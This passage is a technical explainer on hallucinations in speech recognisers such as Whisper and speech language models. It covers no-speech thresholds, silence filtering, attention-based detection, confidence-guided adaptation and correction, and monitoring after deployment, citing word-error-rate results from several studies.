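Overconfidence in the transcribed words can disable Whisper's no-speech check. By default, Whisper discards a stretch as silent only if the no-speech probability is high and the average log-probability is below −1. Suppose it transcribes the hum of a ventilator as "thanks for watching", with a no-speech probability of 0.9 and a typical token probability of 0.6. The average log-probability is about −0.5, so Whisper keeps the text. The phrase is also too short to fail the compression check.

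Some installations lack these checks. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running large models, does not offer Whisper's three thresholds. A team that moves its recogniser to new software should check that the new software still applies them.

Removing silence and noise before transcription can work better than changing Whisper's settings, but only with a good speech detector. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before or after short spoken sentences, which raised Whisper's WER to 104.8%. Limiting the search to a single candidate transcript did not help (107.2%), while a setting that skips long silences around suspected hallucinations lowered the WER to 39.8%. Removing everything that Silero, a separate speech detection model, did not identify as speech lowered it to 8.0%, but using the WebRTC detector instead lowered it only to 68.3%. Deleting repeated text and common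 hallucinated phrases from the transcripts lowered the WER to 17.1% without Silero and to 6.5% with it. The researchers did not test Whisper's retries, so these results don't show how much the retries help.

Phrase lists can also delete real speech, since people do say "thanks for watching". Training a recogniser to output no words when nobody is speaking carries a similar risk. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on non-speech audio. It wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for the large original model. However, it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original.

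Zolkepli then trained Whisper on non-speech audio and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent. The best version wrote words on one of 42 silent clips, down from 26, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. But its WER on audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. A team should therefore test any such fix on real speech as well as silence.

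A recogniser's internal values can help too. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted these values in Whisper's encoder during transcription. This reduced the large model's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

### Detecting hallucinations from attention

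When a speech language model writes a token, its attention heads give weights to different parts of the audio and the text so far. In a correct transcript, the weights of some heads move steadily through the recording. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) shows an example of a hallucination in which these weights stay near the start of the recording.

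Their detector measures how much attention goes to the audio rather than the model's own text, how much this pattern changes between tokens, and how widely the attention spreads over the audio and over the text. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a hallucination score for the whole transcript. The researchers trained it on 40,000 recordings of parliamentary speeches in four languages, then tested it on other parliamentary speeches and on CALLHOME, a collection of telephone conversations.

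The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for finding hallucinations. The detector used 300 measurements, and entropy is the average uncertainty per token:

| Model | Parliament: entropy | Parliament: detector | Phone calls: entropy | Phone calls: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Voxtral-3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The detector was clearly better on familiar speech, but on phone calls it lost most of its advantage for Voxtral and did worse than entropy for Qwen2-Audio. Waldendorf and colleagues note that the detector's area for Qwen2-Audio was similar on both kinds of speech, and blame a badly placed threshold for its false alarms. But the ranking probably got worse as well, because the area rises automatically with the share of hallucinations, and they made up 20.6% of the phone transcripts but only 1.1% to 5.7% of the parliamentary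 ones, depending on the language.

The threshold certainly failed on phone calls, where different versions of the detector flagged 67% to 79% of Qwen2-Audio's transcripts, more than three times the share that actually contained hallucinations. For Voxtral, a version with only 99 measurements raised the area under the curve on phone calls to 0.64, but it still flagged 30% of transcripts when 15.8% contained hallucinations. A team would need labelled phone calls to set a useful threshold.

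The labels were also imperfect. The automatic rule that produced them found only 44% of the hallucinations people had marked, although 98% of the cases it flagged were real hallucinations. The detector may therefore miss milder cases.

### Feeding confidence back into the recogniser

Entropy minimisation adapts a recogniser to each new recording by changing its parameters so that its probabilities become more concentrated. If "fifty" has a probability of 0.9 and "fifteen" 0.1, this pushes "fifty" towards 1, even if the speaker said "fifteen".

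Accepting only Whisper's most confident transcripts can mean choosing some of its worst. Fang and colleagues chose 100 audiobook recordings with added Gaussian noise, a steady hiss, because Whisper was highly confident in its transcripts of them. The smallest Whisper model had a WER of 83.6% on these recordings, compared with 45.1% on a full test set with this kind of noise at 10 dB. Fang and colleagues do not explain why the confident transcripts were worse. Whisper may have repeated itself, since each repetition makes the next one more probable.

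SUTA, a method based on entropy minimisation, raised the WER on these recordings to 122.4%. A rate above 100% means there were more errors than spoken words, so the transcripts must have contained many invented words.

Fang and colleagues' own method gets its feedback from a model outside the recogniser. Whisper produces several transcripts of a recording, and CLAP, which compares sounds with text, scores how well each one matches the audio. The method then adjusts Whisper's parameters to make the better-scoring transcripts more probable, transcribes the recording again, and restores the original parameters before the next recording. The resulting WER is still 45.2%, or nearly one error for every two spoken words.

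The 100 recordings were an extreme case. The table gives the average WER on full test sets:

| Test | No adaptation | SUTA | Outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight everyday noises at 10 dB | 32.7% | 32.3% | 28.6% |
| Six non-native accents | 32.1% | 32.6% | 28.2% |

SUTA made little difference on average, but it lowered the WER from 40.8% to 33.8% with noise from neighbours and raised it from 36.9% to 40.1% with background chatter. SGEM, a confidence-based method that reduces uncertainty over whole transcripts, also improved results on the 100 confident recordings. A team without reference transcripts cannot tell whether adaptation has helped, because confidence may rise even when accuracy falls.

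### Helping a language model correct transcripts

A language model can use context to correct a transcript, but it may also change words that were right. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues tested whether confidence scores could prevent this. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on 130,000 pairs of recogniser output and correct text for speech from people with Parkinson's disease. In one version, each word came with an entropy-based confidence score. For example, the input "how many rafelles", with a score of 0.61 on the last word, should become "how many refills".

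The researchers also tried sending a transcript for correction only if one of its words scored below a threshold:

| Test set | Uncorrected WER | Correct everything | Correct if a word scores low | Show scores to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, shared texts | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 4.95% |
| Parkinson's, individual texts and free speech | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.48% |
| TORGO, other speech disorders | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

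On TORGO, which was unlike the training data, correcting everything nearly doubled the WER. Using confidence scores prevented that increase, but the resulting WER was only 0.25 percentage points lower than that of the uncorrected transcripts. The large improvement on shared texts did not depend on confidence scores, and probably came partly from the same texts being in the language model's training data.

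Even the small gains are uncertain. Hernandez and colleagues report the best of several settings for each test set, and other settings raised the WER. With transcripts from a version of Whisper, correction changed the WER on TORGO from 8.64% to between 8.51% and 15.40%, depending on how they calculated the scores. A team should choose the setting on separate recordings and keep the original transcript so that an editor can undo bad corrections.

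### What to monitor after deployment

Microphones, speakers and software change after a team has set its thresholds. Several warning signs need no transcripts, and the team should track them separately for each site, device and version of the recogniser:

- the average confidence and the share of words below the threshold
- the number of words per second of detected speech, which falls when the recogniser leaves words out
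- text where a speech detector finds no speech
- the same token repeated six or more times in a row
- common invented phrases such as "thanks for watching"

Zolkepli found Whisper's failures without human annotators by looking for repeated tokens and for text where no speech was detected. The share of clips with these failures ranged from 0.01% in carefully selected read speech to 54.7% in unselected video soundtracks. A low rate in a clean test set is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in recordings from a busy ward.

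If the recognizer outputs "pin" with high confidence whenever a New Zealander says "pen", neither these signs nor editors' corrections of low-scoring words can reveal the error. The team therefore also needs transcripts of a random sample of accepted recordings, including some that produced no text.

Suppose the team expects 3% of accepted words to be wrong and checks one word from each of 600 speakers. It should find about 18 errors, with a standard error of about four. Thirty errors would be strong evidence that accuracy has fallen. The team should then send all recordings from the affected site or group to editors until it has labelled enough new speech to reset the threshold.

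The team should also keep a fixed set of labelled recordings and test the system on them after every update to the recogniser or surrounding software. If a new version is more accurate but gives higher confidence scores to its remaining errors, more errors could pass the old threshold.
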